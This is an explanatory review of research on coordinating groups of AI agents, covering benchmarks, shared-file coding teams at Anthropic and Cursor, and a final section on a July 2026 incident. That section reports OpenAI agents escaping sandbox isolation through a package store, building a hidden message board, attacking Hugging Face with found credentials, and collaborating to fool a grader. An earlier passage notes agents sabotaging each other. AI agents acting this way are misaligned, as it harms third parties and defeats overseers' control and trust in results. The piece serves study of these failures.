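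Tasks with the same pattern of communication can differ greatly in difficulty. One aggregation task is to compute a checksum, a number calculated from all the data so that changing any one item changes the result. A collector can gather the pieces just as it does for the largest number, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 6% on the checksum, compared with 93% on the largest number. The checksum involves harder arithmetic and also requires data from every agent. A collector that has heard from 95 of 100 agents has a 95% chance of having seen the largest number, but its checksum will almost certainly be wrong.

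The researchers also report that groups did worse when a leader emerged, defined as an agent that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On shuffle tasks, no run with a leader succeeded, compared with a third of those without. They suggest that the leader was overwhelmed with data, but group size could also explain part of the result. Small groups succeed more often anyway, and leaders are presumably rarer in them. In a pair, for example, an agent counts as a leader only if it receives more than three times as many messages as the other.

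### Agents that can talk only to their neighbours

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) restricts communication instead of dividing up data, by letting agents exchange messages only with their neighbours in a fixed network. Its five tasks come from distributed computing. In the consensus task, all the agents must give the same answer, 0 or 1. In the colouring task, each agent must pick a different group from each of its neighbours, as colleagues working side by side might divide up roles.

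For the consensus task, the agents had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between the two agents farthest apart. This is enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. In networks of 4 to 16 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every instance. On colouring, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 62%. These models were therefore better at doing the same thing than at doing different things, which is a problem when copies of a model have to divide up work.

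In a test of larger networks with a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to near zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. However, a single agent's mistake can fail the whole group, so the score can be near zero even when nearly all the agents are correct. If each of 100 agents independently does its part correctly 97% of the time, the group succeeds only about 5% of the time.

In *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) reran the tasks with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on six topologies, including chains, hierarchies and networks with a few well-connected hubs. Agents reached consensus consistently only on the fully connected topology, where it took three rounds at every size. Colouring scores held up much better as the number of agents grew, with 100 agents scoring 97% to 98% on some sparse networks. Those scores presumably include partial credit,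 since each configuration ran only once. Agents can settle a colouring largely with their neighbours, whereas consensus requires the whole network to agree.

The results of Orogat and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that topology, not the intelligence of the agents, governs coordination. Even the sparse networks had 2D + 1 rounds, enough for information to cross them, and the two models that solved every consensus instance in the original study did so on sparse networks. Those networks had at most 16 agents, and the same models might have failed with 100. It seems more likely that sparse connections make the task harder and that the model determines how much difficulty a group can handle. The main text of the rerun doesn't name the model used for this test.

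Full connection sometimes used fewer tokens than sparser networks. To elect a leader, 100 fully connected agents used 2.8 million tokens in three rounds, while a sparse network of the same size used 10.4 million in fifteen. Full connection also sometimes produced worse results. When 50 agents had to pair off, the fully connected group scored 24% and a hierarchy scored 80%, presumably because agents with 49 possible partners made conflicting choices and had only three rounds to resolve them.

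Transcripts from the original experiments suggest that some groups failed because they agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Others never discussed one, and each agent followed its own plan without telling its neighbours. Grötschla and colleagues also found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the network and strategies that didn't work. The experiments included no attacker, but an agent that deliberately sent false claims would presumably have misled the others easily.

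Messages can also change what agents do without helping the group. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models as agents on a grid, where they had to catch prey, gather food, push an obstacle or move in step. Each agent saw only the surrounding 5 × 5 squares and could send short, anonymous messages to nearby agents. On several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next move better than what it could see. Yet the content of messages was only weakly related to the group's success. How the agents moved and acted together predicted success much better.

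The effect of group size in these experiments depended on the task. Sixteen agents were better than eight at pushing an obstacle, because their forces add up, but worse at gathering food, probably because they got in each other's way. Groups of twelve were best at catching prey. Ruan and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

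### Exchanging vectors instead of text

Agents can communicate by exchanging vectors instead of words. A language model represents each token internally as a vector, a long list of numbers that it transforms layer by layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, the list has 2,048 numbers. When the model writes text, it uses its final vector to choose a single token, which discards much of the vector's detail. Agents that exchange vectors can pass on more of that detail.

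In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (September 2026), Vatnsdal, Gopal and colleagues tried this with simulated robots that had to fly together in a commanded direction. Every robot ran Qwen3-1.7B and received a command such as "go east". An added network combined the model's internal vector with measurements of the robot's own motion and the robots around it, and exchanged vectors with robots up to four metres away. It made four exchanges per control step, so information could travel across four links. The network then produced the robot's acceleration and a vector that it fed back into the language model.

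The researchers compared this with a version in which each robot's prompt described its neighbours' positions and velocities in words. A flock of 64 broke into 15 groups and flew at half the commanded speed, a worse result than with no communication. The model used most of its reasoning on the neighbours, which left little for working out which way to go. With vectors, flocks of up to 1,024 robots stayed together, although the researchers had trained the system only on flocks of 32 and 64. The error in direction fell from 2.8 degrees with eight robots to 0.3 degrees with 1,024.

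This is weak evidence that vectors are better than language in general. The robots in the text version couldn't hold a conversation or decide what to tell each other, and a larger model might have handled the long descriptions. The researchers also trained the added network specifically for this task by having it imitate a controller that could see the whole flock.

A central controller didn't solve the problem either. Vatnsdal and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, in charge of all the robots. It interpreted the command correctly but couldn't keep large flocks together, and it sometimes returned more or fewer instructions than there were robots.

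Copies of a model can use each other's vectors more easily than unlike models can, because the meaning of a vector depends on the weights. A vector from a given layer of one copy has the same meaning at that layer of another. Unlike models may use vectors of different lengths. Qwen3-0.6B uses 1,024 numbers and Qwen3-4B uses 2,560, although both belong to the same family as the robots' model. Even when the lengths match, training assigns different roles to the numbers, so the models would need a trained translator between them. Vatnsdal and colleagues tested only flocks in which all the robots had identical language models and identical added networks.

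The larger flocks steered more accurately because each robot reasoned about the command separately and their errors partly cancelled out. This stopped working when the command was vague. Giving the robots several equally vague wordings didn't help, but giving a quarter of them a clearer wording did. This fits the earlier point that averaging across copies reduces their independent errors but not the misunderstandings they share.

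Vector messages are harder to supervise than text. A person or an automatic monitor can read text messages and notice a false claim or a suspicious plan, but a human reader can't interpret the lists of 256 numbers that the robots exchanged.

### Limits of mathematics and limits of models

Some of these limits are mathematical, and better models won't remove them. Information crosses at most one link per round, so a ring of 100 agents needs 50 rounds to spread it to everyone, however capable the agents are. An agent that reads at most nine messages per round can know about at most ten agents (including itself) after one round and 100 after two. If every agent has to submit a complete sorted list, each must receive all the other agents' numbers in some form, not just a summary.

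Designers can often avoid such limits by changing the links between agents or the task. Liu and colleagues required every agent to give the complete answer, which makes shuffle tasks especially demanding. A group sorting a large list could instead leave each agent with one section of the sorted list.

Most of the failures in these experiments occurred because the models stopped too early, miscalculated or failed to settle on one answer. The groups had time left, since failed runs took an average of 12.7 of the 100 rounds allowed. They usually had enough context too. Agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 used an average of 7.5% of theirs, and 100 agents' shares of the information, averaging about 312 tokens each, would together fill only a quarter of one agent's context.

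Stronger models would probably do better. Liu and colleagues tested three open models from 2025, and the best scored 4.5 times as high as the weakest. Better tools would help too. The agents could send and read messages and submit answers, but they couldn't run code, so they had to calculate checksums and standard deviations in text. A simple program could do the same arithmetic exactly.

Better procedures can also raise success without a change of model. Adding a planning round before the exchange of data improved DeepSeek-V3.1's results from 40% to 47% on chain tasks and from 12% to 18% on shuffle tasks, but helped little on aggregation.

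Stronger models will lose or misread fewer messages, but the risk of missing information still grows with the number of agents an answer depends on. A list of which agents have reported so far would help. With one, the agent that submitted after hearing from 28 others could have seen that 71 were still missing.

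## Teams that work through shared files and code

A list of which agents have reported is a simple form of shared state, meaning information about the work that every member of a group can read and update. Agents that write software together rely on shared state for almost everything. They coordinate much of their work through what they leave in the project's files. For example, a failing test shows the next agent what to fix.

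### Claims, locks and merge conflicts

Suppose agents A and B both open version 5 of a file. A adds a function and saves version 6. B, still working from version 5, corrects a spelling mistake and saves the whole file as version 7, which deletes A's function without giving either agent an error message. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) considers such silent losses inevitable when independent processes share state. Agents can also act on stale information, for example by trying to fix a listed bug that another agent fixed ten minutes earlier.

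A lock prevents the lost change by letting only one agent at a time edit the file while the others wait. The main alternative, optimistic concurrency control, lets every agent read and edit freely, but the store rejects a change if the file has changed since the agent read it. B's save would fail, and B would have to make the correction again in version 6. Optimistic control avoids the waiting but makes agents repeat work when their edits conflict, so it is better when agents rarely edit the same thing at once.

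Software teams usually keep their files in Git, a program that records every change to a project. Each agent edits its own copy and then submits a set of changes, called a commit, to the main copy. Git automatically combines edits to different parts of a file. If two agents have changed the same lines, it reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what to keep. Git can also merge changes that break the program without reporting a conflict, for example when one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file.

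Git suits code, where most edits affect a few neighbouring lines. According to Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, it works much worse for prose notes, which agents summarise and reorganise. When Chroma used Git for its agents' shared notes, it lost more finished work than with any other method it tried.

The number of collisions, where two agents edit the same file, grows roughly with the square of the group's size. If each agent edits one of 1,000 files at random, 16 agents form 120 pairs, and the expected number of pairs editing the same file is 0.12. With 200 agents it is about 20, and with 1,000 it is about 500. Real groups probably have more collisions, because copies of the same model behave similarly and almost every task involves certain files.

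A claim reserves a whole task, possibly for hours, so that two agents don't both start it. The claim goes stale if the agent holding it crashes or fails to release it. A common remedy is a lease, a claim that expires unless the agent renews it. With a 30-minute lease, a crashed agent blocks its task for half an hour at most. But a slow agent may lose its task to another, then finish and overwrite the newer work. To prevent this, the store can number the claims on each task and reject any change made under an old claim.

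### A compiler written by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. No agent directed the others, and they could communicate only through the project itself.

To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement" in a folder of current tasks and submitted it to the main copy. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, submitted its work and deleted the claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. A simple loop then started a new session with no memory of the previous one,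 so the agent had to read progress files in the project to find out where the work stood.

Over two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still needed GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

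The agents worked well in parallel as long as they had hundreds of failing tests to choose from. Building the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, amounted to one huge test. On that task, 16 agents were no better than one because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by changing the test. A new program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. A failure pointed to the files in that smaller set. Each agent had a different set, so the agents found different bugs. Carlini also gave each agent its own random sample of the ordinary tests for quick checks. These random choices gave the agents different starting points, which they would not have found on their own.

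The experiment had no central controller, but Carlini did some of a controller's work. He wrote the tests, broke up the kernel problem and gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. He also did not compare the team with a single agent or a directed group, so the experiment shows that 16 agents can build a large program this way, but not that it is the best way.

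### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also started with agents of equal rank. They coordinated through one shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that locking this file slowed 20 agents to the pace of two or three, and gave the figure as one to three in a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it.

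A single lock can do this because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each piece of work takes an agent an hour, including 24 minutes holding the lock, the group finishes at most 60 / 24 = 2.5 pieces per hour, whether it has three agents or twenty. Carlini's agents avoided this bottleneck because each claim was a separate file that blocked only one task. Git also enforced their claims, whereas Cursor's agents could ignore the lock.

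Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which reduced the waiting. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard parts.

Cursor's next designs separated planning from execution. An early version had a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge that decided whether to continue, but no cycle could end until the slowest worker finished. Cursor then had one agent both plan and supervise. That agent was overloaded, so it started too few tasks and declared the work complete too early.

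Lin describes the version that Cursor kept. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and creates tasks, and it can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers take tasks, work in their own copies of the project without communicating with each other, and send a report to the planner that requested the work. This is a hierarchy with a central controller at the top, although the root planner isn't told which worker takes which task.

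Cursor used the system to write a web browser. In about a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code, making roughly 1,000 commits per hour at their peak. Lin speaks of hundreds of workers running at once, though he told Willison in an interview that the number peaked at about 2,000 agents. The browser was a proof of concept, well short of polished software.

More control didn't always help. Cursor added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the group down, because a single typo could stop everyone and many agents would rush to fix it at once. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a final clean-up before release. Carlini, however, tightened the checks when new features kept breaking old ones. Both choices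 make sense, since a strict check delays hundreds of agents far more than it delays Carlini's 16.

### Seventy thousand merge conflicts

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared the browser system with a redesigned one. Both had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code, its tests or the internet. Both used planners and workers, with the same models and the same time budget. Because both systems were hierarchies, the comparison provides little evidence about groups without one.

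After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. The new system eventually reached 100% with every combination of models. The models had presumably been trained on SQLite's public source code, so a less familiar program might have been harder.

Coordination improved far more than the scores did. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in about two hours before Cursor paused it. One file, which 1,173 different agents had edited, had 7,771 of those conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, with at most 47 in any one file.

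Much of the drop came from making fewer commits. The old system committed about 70 times as fast, so the new one must have made roughly 1,000 commits in its first two hours. If it continued at that pace, it could still have had up to one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit before. (Cursor's figure of 1,000 commits per second, a peak for the new system, can't describe this run.)

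The old system also duplicated work at the planning level. Planners that didn't know about each other designed the same component in different ways, and the project ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Separating planners from workers meant that workers no longer needed to coordinate, but planners still needed to coordinate with each other.

Cursor now requires each planner to make sure that no question is decided in more than one of the areas it delegates. Planners record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked link to it. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them. A neutral agent also resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves,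 so this judgement changed with experience or scale.

The agents also maintain what Cursor calls a Field Guide, a folder of lessons whose index every new agent receives at the start. Its length limit forces the agents to choose what to keep. Lin calls the early results promising but doesn't measure the guide's effect separately. Such a guide can save later agents from repeating a mistake, but a wrong or malicious entry would reach every new agent.

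### Groups of up to 80 agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of hierarchy. Researchers gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. They varied the prompt, instructing the agents to form teams, to fill listed roles, or to take assignments from one agent appointed CEO. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. This suggests that appointing a leader is not enough, but naming a CEO in a prompt is a much weaker form of hierarchy than Cursor's separation of planning from execution.

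The choice of model mattered more. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which are requests to merge code into the main copy. Groups of 80 agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but merged few, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. A low number of conflicts is therefore not enough to show that agents cooperate well, since they may hardly be working together.

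Copies that start at the same time also tend to make the same first move. In an early run, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of development) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Random choice would spread agents out better. If 30 agents each picked one of 30 tasks at random, they would cover about 19 on average. If they claimed tasks instead, they could cover all 30.

The same similarity can overload a shared resource. When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate in any other way, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

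Anthropic's search for security flaws suited groups without a leader much better. A group of 45 agents running Mythos Preview chose where to look in 15 software projects, shared findings on a forum and reviewed each other's work. A separate agent judged the final submissions. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and inside those areas both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search, not from communication.

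Agents with incompatible instructions are harder to help. In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, and none of them knew about the others at first. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them and sabotaged each other's work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Locks and merge tools can't resolve this conflict. The agents need to discover it and then either compromise or ask someone with authority over all of them, and in some runs they did ask for a human.

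### Controlled comparisons of coordination methods

The engineering cases changed many things at once. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, kept the agents, the model and the tasks the same and varied the method of coordination. The study covers eight methods but reports detailed results for four:

- **Coordinator:** one agent analyses the task and assigns roles to the others, which then work in parallel.
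- **Sequential:** agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the completed work of those before it, then chooses a role or sits out.
- **Broadcast:** all agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices.
- **Shared:** all agents choose at the same time, using a record of roles from previous tasks.

With eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, the sequential method scored 0.724 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, the coordinator 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and shared 0.503. With 16 agents on complex tasks, the sequential method beat the coordinator by 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% for DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

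Dochkina's finding that sequential groups beat "fully autonomous" ones by 44% should be interpreted carefully. The "fully autonomous" agents used the shared method, in which they can't see each other's work on the current task, so they unsurprisingly take the same roles. Carlini's agents could see each other's current work, and in that respect were closer to the sequential method, where each agent can see from the finished work what is missing.

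However, the sequential method is slow in large groups. If each agent needs a minute, 256 agents working in sequence take more than four hours, while a coordinator with 256 agents takes about two minutes because the other agents work in parallel. The last agent in the sequence also has to read the output of the 255 others.

The study's largest test supports less than its title and abstract suggest. Groups of 64 and 256 agents scored 0.964 and 0.967, a difference well within chance, so the extra 192 agents did not harm quality but were not shown to improve it. The tasks were simple, with three to five steps and no dependencies, and the running time barely rose with group size, so the agents can't have worked one after another. In the 256-agent groups, about 45% of the agents did nothing. Dochkina describes the scaling as sub-linear, but also reports that four times as many agents cost 4.6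 times as much.

Other reasons for caution are that Dochkina generated the tasks artificially, had another AI model grade the answers, and reported 25,000 runs in the abstract, although the listed experiments add up to 20,810. Still, the earlier systems in the study's comparison were much smaller. The largest, AgentNet, had about 12 agents and routes tasks along selected paths between them.

Letting agents choose their own roles also seems to help only if the model is capable enough. In groups of eight agents, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% compared with fixed roles but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%.

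Kim and colleagues tested groups of agents on real benchmarks and, unlike Dochkina, also tested a single agent. The table shows how much better or worse each type of group did than one agent with the same computing budget.

| Task | Central controller | Decentralized peers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
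| Planning in a game | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Peers did better than a controlled group on three of the four tasks and only slightly worse on the fourth, and they sent no more messages. The case for a controller in this study therefore rests mainly on error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a controlled group. These figures estimate, from the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often tasks failed. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues divide a group's failure rate by that of a single agent, and this factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On financial analysis, the factor for a controlled group was 0.57, because it failed in 36.9% of cases and a single agent failed in 65.1%.

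Groups did worse on planning because they divided the work unnecessarily. A single agent could make a wall in the game in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it. A group with a central controller assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. Every type of group also did 2% to 15% worse than one agent on a benchmark of software repairs. But each repair fixes a single bug, which is a much smaller job than writing a compiler.

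### Which work needs a hierarchy

Agents without a controller work best on searches and collections of independent repairs. They need to claim tasks so that they don't duplicate work, and they need a reliable test or reviewer to reject bad results, but nobody has to tell them what to do next. The direct evidence comes from groups of up to 16 agents for the compiler and 45 for the security search. Larger groups would probably work too if there were enough separate tasks, since agents with separate tasks have little to coordinate.

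A lead agent can also split up research questions with only modest drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and creates other agents to search in parallel. This makes sense when a question has to be divided before the search can start, although Kim and colleagues' results on web browsing suggest that peers can do at least as well.

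Some hierarchy looks useful for a large program whose parts depend on each other, mainly because somebody has to make each design decision once. Cursor's experience with hundreds of agents, and possibly 2,000, supports this. But its flat group had only 20 agents and a badly designed lock, and Cursor also changed its models and prompts during the work. Nobody seems to have tested a large flat group with the merge agent, shared decisions and version control that Cursor built later. Such a group might also develop its own leaders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

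One agent usually handles a chain of dependent steps better than several, which fits the general advice in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

Agents can also work freely most of the time but coordinate more strictly before risky steps. CoAct requires agents to agree before an action that changes shared state, but an agent can read files or try an idea in its own copy without asking. Optimistic concurrency control can reject a change that was based on an old version, but it can't check whether the change is a good idea.

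Asking every agent to approve every change would take a lot of work. If 16 agents each make ten changes an hour and need approval from the other 15, the group needs 2,400 approvals an hour. With 1,000 agents, it needs almost ten million. A large group would have to ask only a few affected agents, or require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. A bad commit is easy to reverse if somebody notices it, so an ordinary test is often enough. Approval makes more sense before deleting a database or publishing a release. The reviewers should preferably include a different model or a person, since copies of the same model may all approve the same mistake.

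## OpenAI's 1,200 agents and their message board, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart built their own communication channel inside a store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it over five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of how they organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote it. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August.

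The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). About 95% of those involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents fetched software packages from the same internal store, a program called Artifactory, which didn't hide one user's activity from another.

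Many agents on the board had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on such a task had a reason to explore its surroundings, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep exploring for days. The agents got past the controls that separated them from each other and from the internet. Much of their joint work was an attempt to fool the automatic grader.

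### A request for help

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. Hours earlier, it had noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents used the same store. At about 23:00 UTC it created a folder whose name asked for ideas, and other agents soon found it and answered in the same way. (OpenAI dates the board to 16:01 UTC, probably because it counts the agent's first test folder instead of its first message.)

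After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so these numbers don't only reflect how fast news of the board spread.

The first message was only a few words long and gave almost no context, yet other agents understood it. METR saw this often and suggests that the agents already shared a lot of context because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. Copies therefore have the advantage of being able to communicate in very short messages.

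Agents had already been using another part of the store as a message board for about five hours, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' traffic brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a new one on 6 July, which erased all the messages, but by 8 July there were new boards.

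Erasing the messages didn't help for long because the agents had also learned the habit of leaving them in training, and the wipe didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's review found cases where an agent left notes in shared infrastructure for its own use, and other agents found them and inferred that they weren't alone. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. METR also notes reports of improvised boards in incidents with other developers' agents.

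### Handles, files in pieces and mailboxes

The board was only a list of names, so the agents needed conventions for everything else. Each agent took a handle, often based on its task, and METR could usually trace a handle to a single agent. A typical message gave the sender's handle, often the recipient's, and a label to reply under. Agents began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top, because the tool they used listed names in reverse alphabetical order.

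METR counted about 63,000 messages, excluding files. Some 37,000 passed on information or ideas, 19,000 were questions or requests, and 7,000 reported results. Almost 25,000 messages were meant for a particular agent. METR classified only about 3,800 further entries as coordination. The categories are rough, but the agents seem to have used the board mostly to share what they knew.

Names have a limited length, so agents cut files into pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. METR identified 5,855 files spread over more than a million entries, or about 180 entries per file, and could decode 4,489 of them. If all the failures came from lost or damaged pieces, and these were independent, each piece had about a 0.15% chance of failing. That is enough to spoil nearly a quarter of the files, because a file needs all its pieces. For the same reason, a collector in a large group rarely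 hears correctly from everyone.

The main listing soon became too long to read. By the evening of 9 July, less than a day after the first message, it had reached 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at roughly four characters per token. An agent called AIC71C therefore created a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave messages for it, and announced it on the board, but none of them ever used it.

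About five hours later, another agent, 23619E, ran into the same problem and apparently reinvented the mailbox on its own. This time it worked, and after another five hours 23619B, an agent with the same task, left a message there. 23619B later made a mailbox too. When a third mailbox appeared, an agent inspected it within seven minutes and copied the idea. That agent's own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. By 13 July, METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

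The convention spread much as names do in the naming game, without a vote or an authority to impose it. But the letters used as names in that game were equally good, while a mailbox saves its users a lot of reading. A useful convention can still fail, as the first mailbox did, because a mailbox only works if the agents with something to send know about it and use it.

### Owners, HOLD and VETO

Agents also needed rules about who could change shared files and tools. They gave many of these files and tools an owner, an agent responsible for keeping them in order. Agents used HOLD to tell others to wait or to leave something alone, and VETO to reject a proposed action. These words served the same purpose as locks and claims in a software project, but nothing enforced them, so the store would not stop an agent that ignored a HOLD.

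One case shows the system working well. A team of agents had built a file and put it in a shared cache, where it belonged to an agent METR calls B. Then the file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Another team member, D, had its own copy and tested it, but hesitated to upload it because only B was supposed to write to the cache. D considered whether breaking that rule was worse than leaving the file missing.

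D looked for a precedent and found that an agent called C had once waited for a while and then made an emergency upload. D decided to do the same and announced a countdown on the board. Nobody vetoed the plan, so D uploaded its copy. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and announced a HOLD on further changes.

A lease would have ended B's claim automatically, but D had to improvise the expiry. D's countdown gave B and the rest of the team a chance to object, and the outcome was clear to everyone who read the board afterwards. The countdown also depended on B's goodwill, because if B had returned earlier and uploaded a different version, the team could not have told from the store which one to keep.

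Another agent used the same procedure badly. It proposed a riskier action, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds, and proceeded when nobody answered. Silence after 40 seconds is weak evidence of consent, because an agent sees new messages only when it reads the board, and a single command can take longer than that. If silence counts as consent, the waiting time needs to fit how often the other agents read the board, and preferably somebody should confirm that they have read the proposal.

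Some agents also violated holds outright. One agent discovered that another had overwritten a shared repository despite a HOLD, and a job the first agent had prepared would have run the wrong program as a result. In another case, an agent remarked that many others were ignoring a hold but decided to obey it anyway.

Agents sometimes treated the board as a source of permission. One asked whether it could use an email account it had found in a hacked system to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent, 38148c judging by its handle, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. 38148c had itself found the credentials that agents used to get into Hugging Face. A different agent concluded that it could use some credentials because no HOLD forbade it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some raised their concerns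 on the board instead.

### An informal hierarchy

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 was running out of time, so it sent the new agent a file with its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent, which called itself PHASEONE with a different suffix, became the most important organiser of the next two days. It complained of duplicated effort and decided to delegate work.

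METR estimates that this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators emerged. Its influence extended beyond its own messages because agents often passed on parts of the assignments they accepted. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

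For example, one agent had proposed a way to learn more about the grader, and several others tried it on 9 July before interest faded. The successor revived the idea, appointed a series of new owners for it, and told them to recruit agents near the end of their budgets. Most attempts failed, but early on 11 July a recruit obtained part of the information with help from at least half a dozen agents.

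The agents formed a hierarchy without a central controller. They could refuse assignments, and most assignments came from agents other than the one at the top. The successor also had no title or special access. Agents that needed direction found it useful because it had its predecessor's notes and enough budget to keep running longer than most of the group.

Leadership changed when the agents turned to attacking Hugging Face. On 10 July, 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The next morning it found a way to obtain internal data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. It quickly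 became a coordinator and, with an agent called LILY, assigned others to parts of the attack, which the agents called lanes. The earlier organiser also sent some assignments but soon seemed to lose interest.

The agents that joined this rush during its busiest hour wanted much the same thing for much the same reasons, so conformity isn't needed to explain much of their agreement. An automatic analysis of 100 of them found that 97 hoped to learn something about the grader, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records, and only 25 were following a direct assignment. Conformity may still have contributed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

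METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. It also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. As of 13 July, the agents had not found the general method they were looking for to fool the grader.

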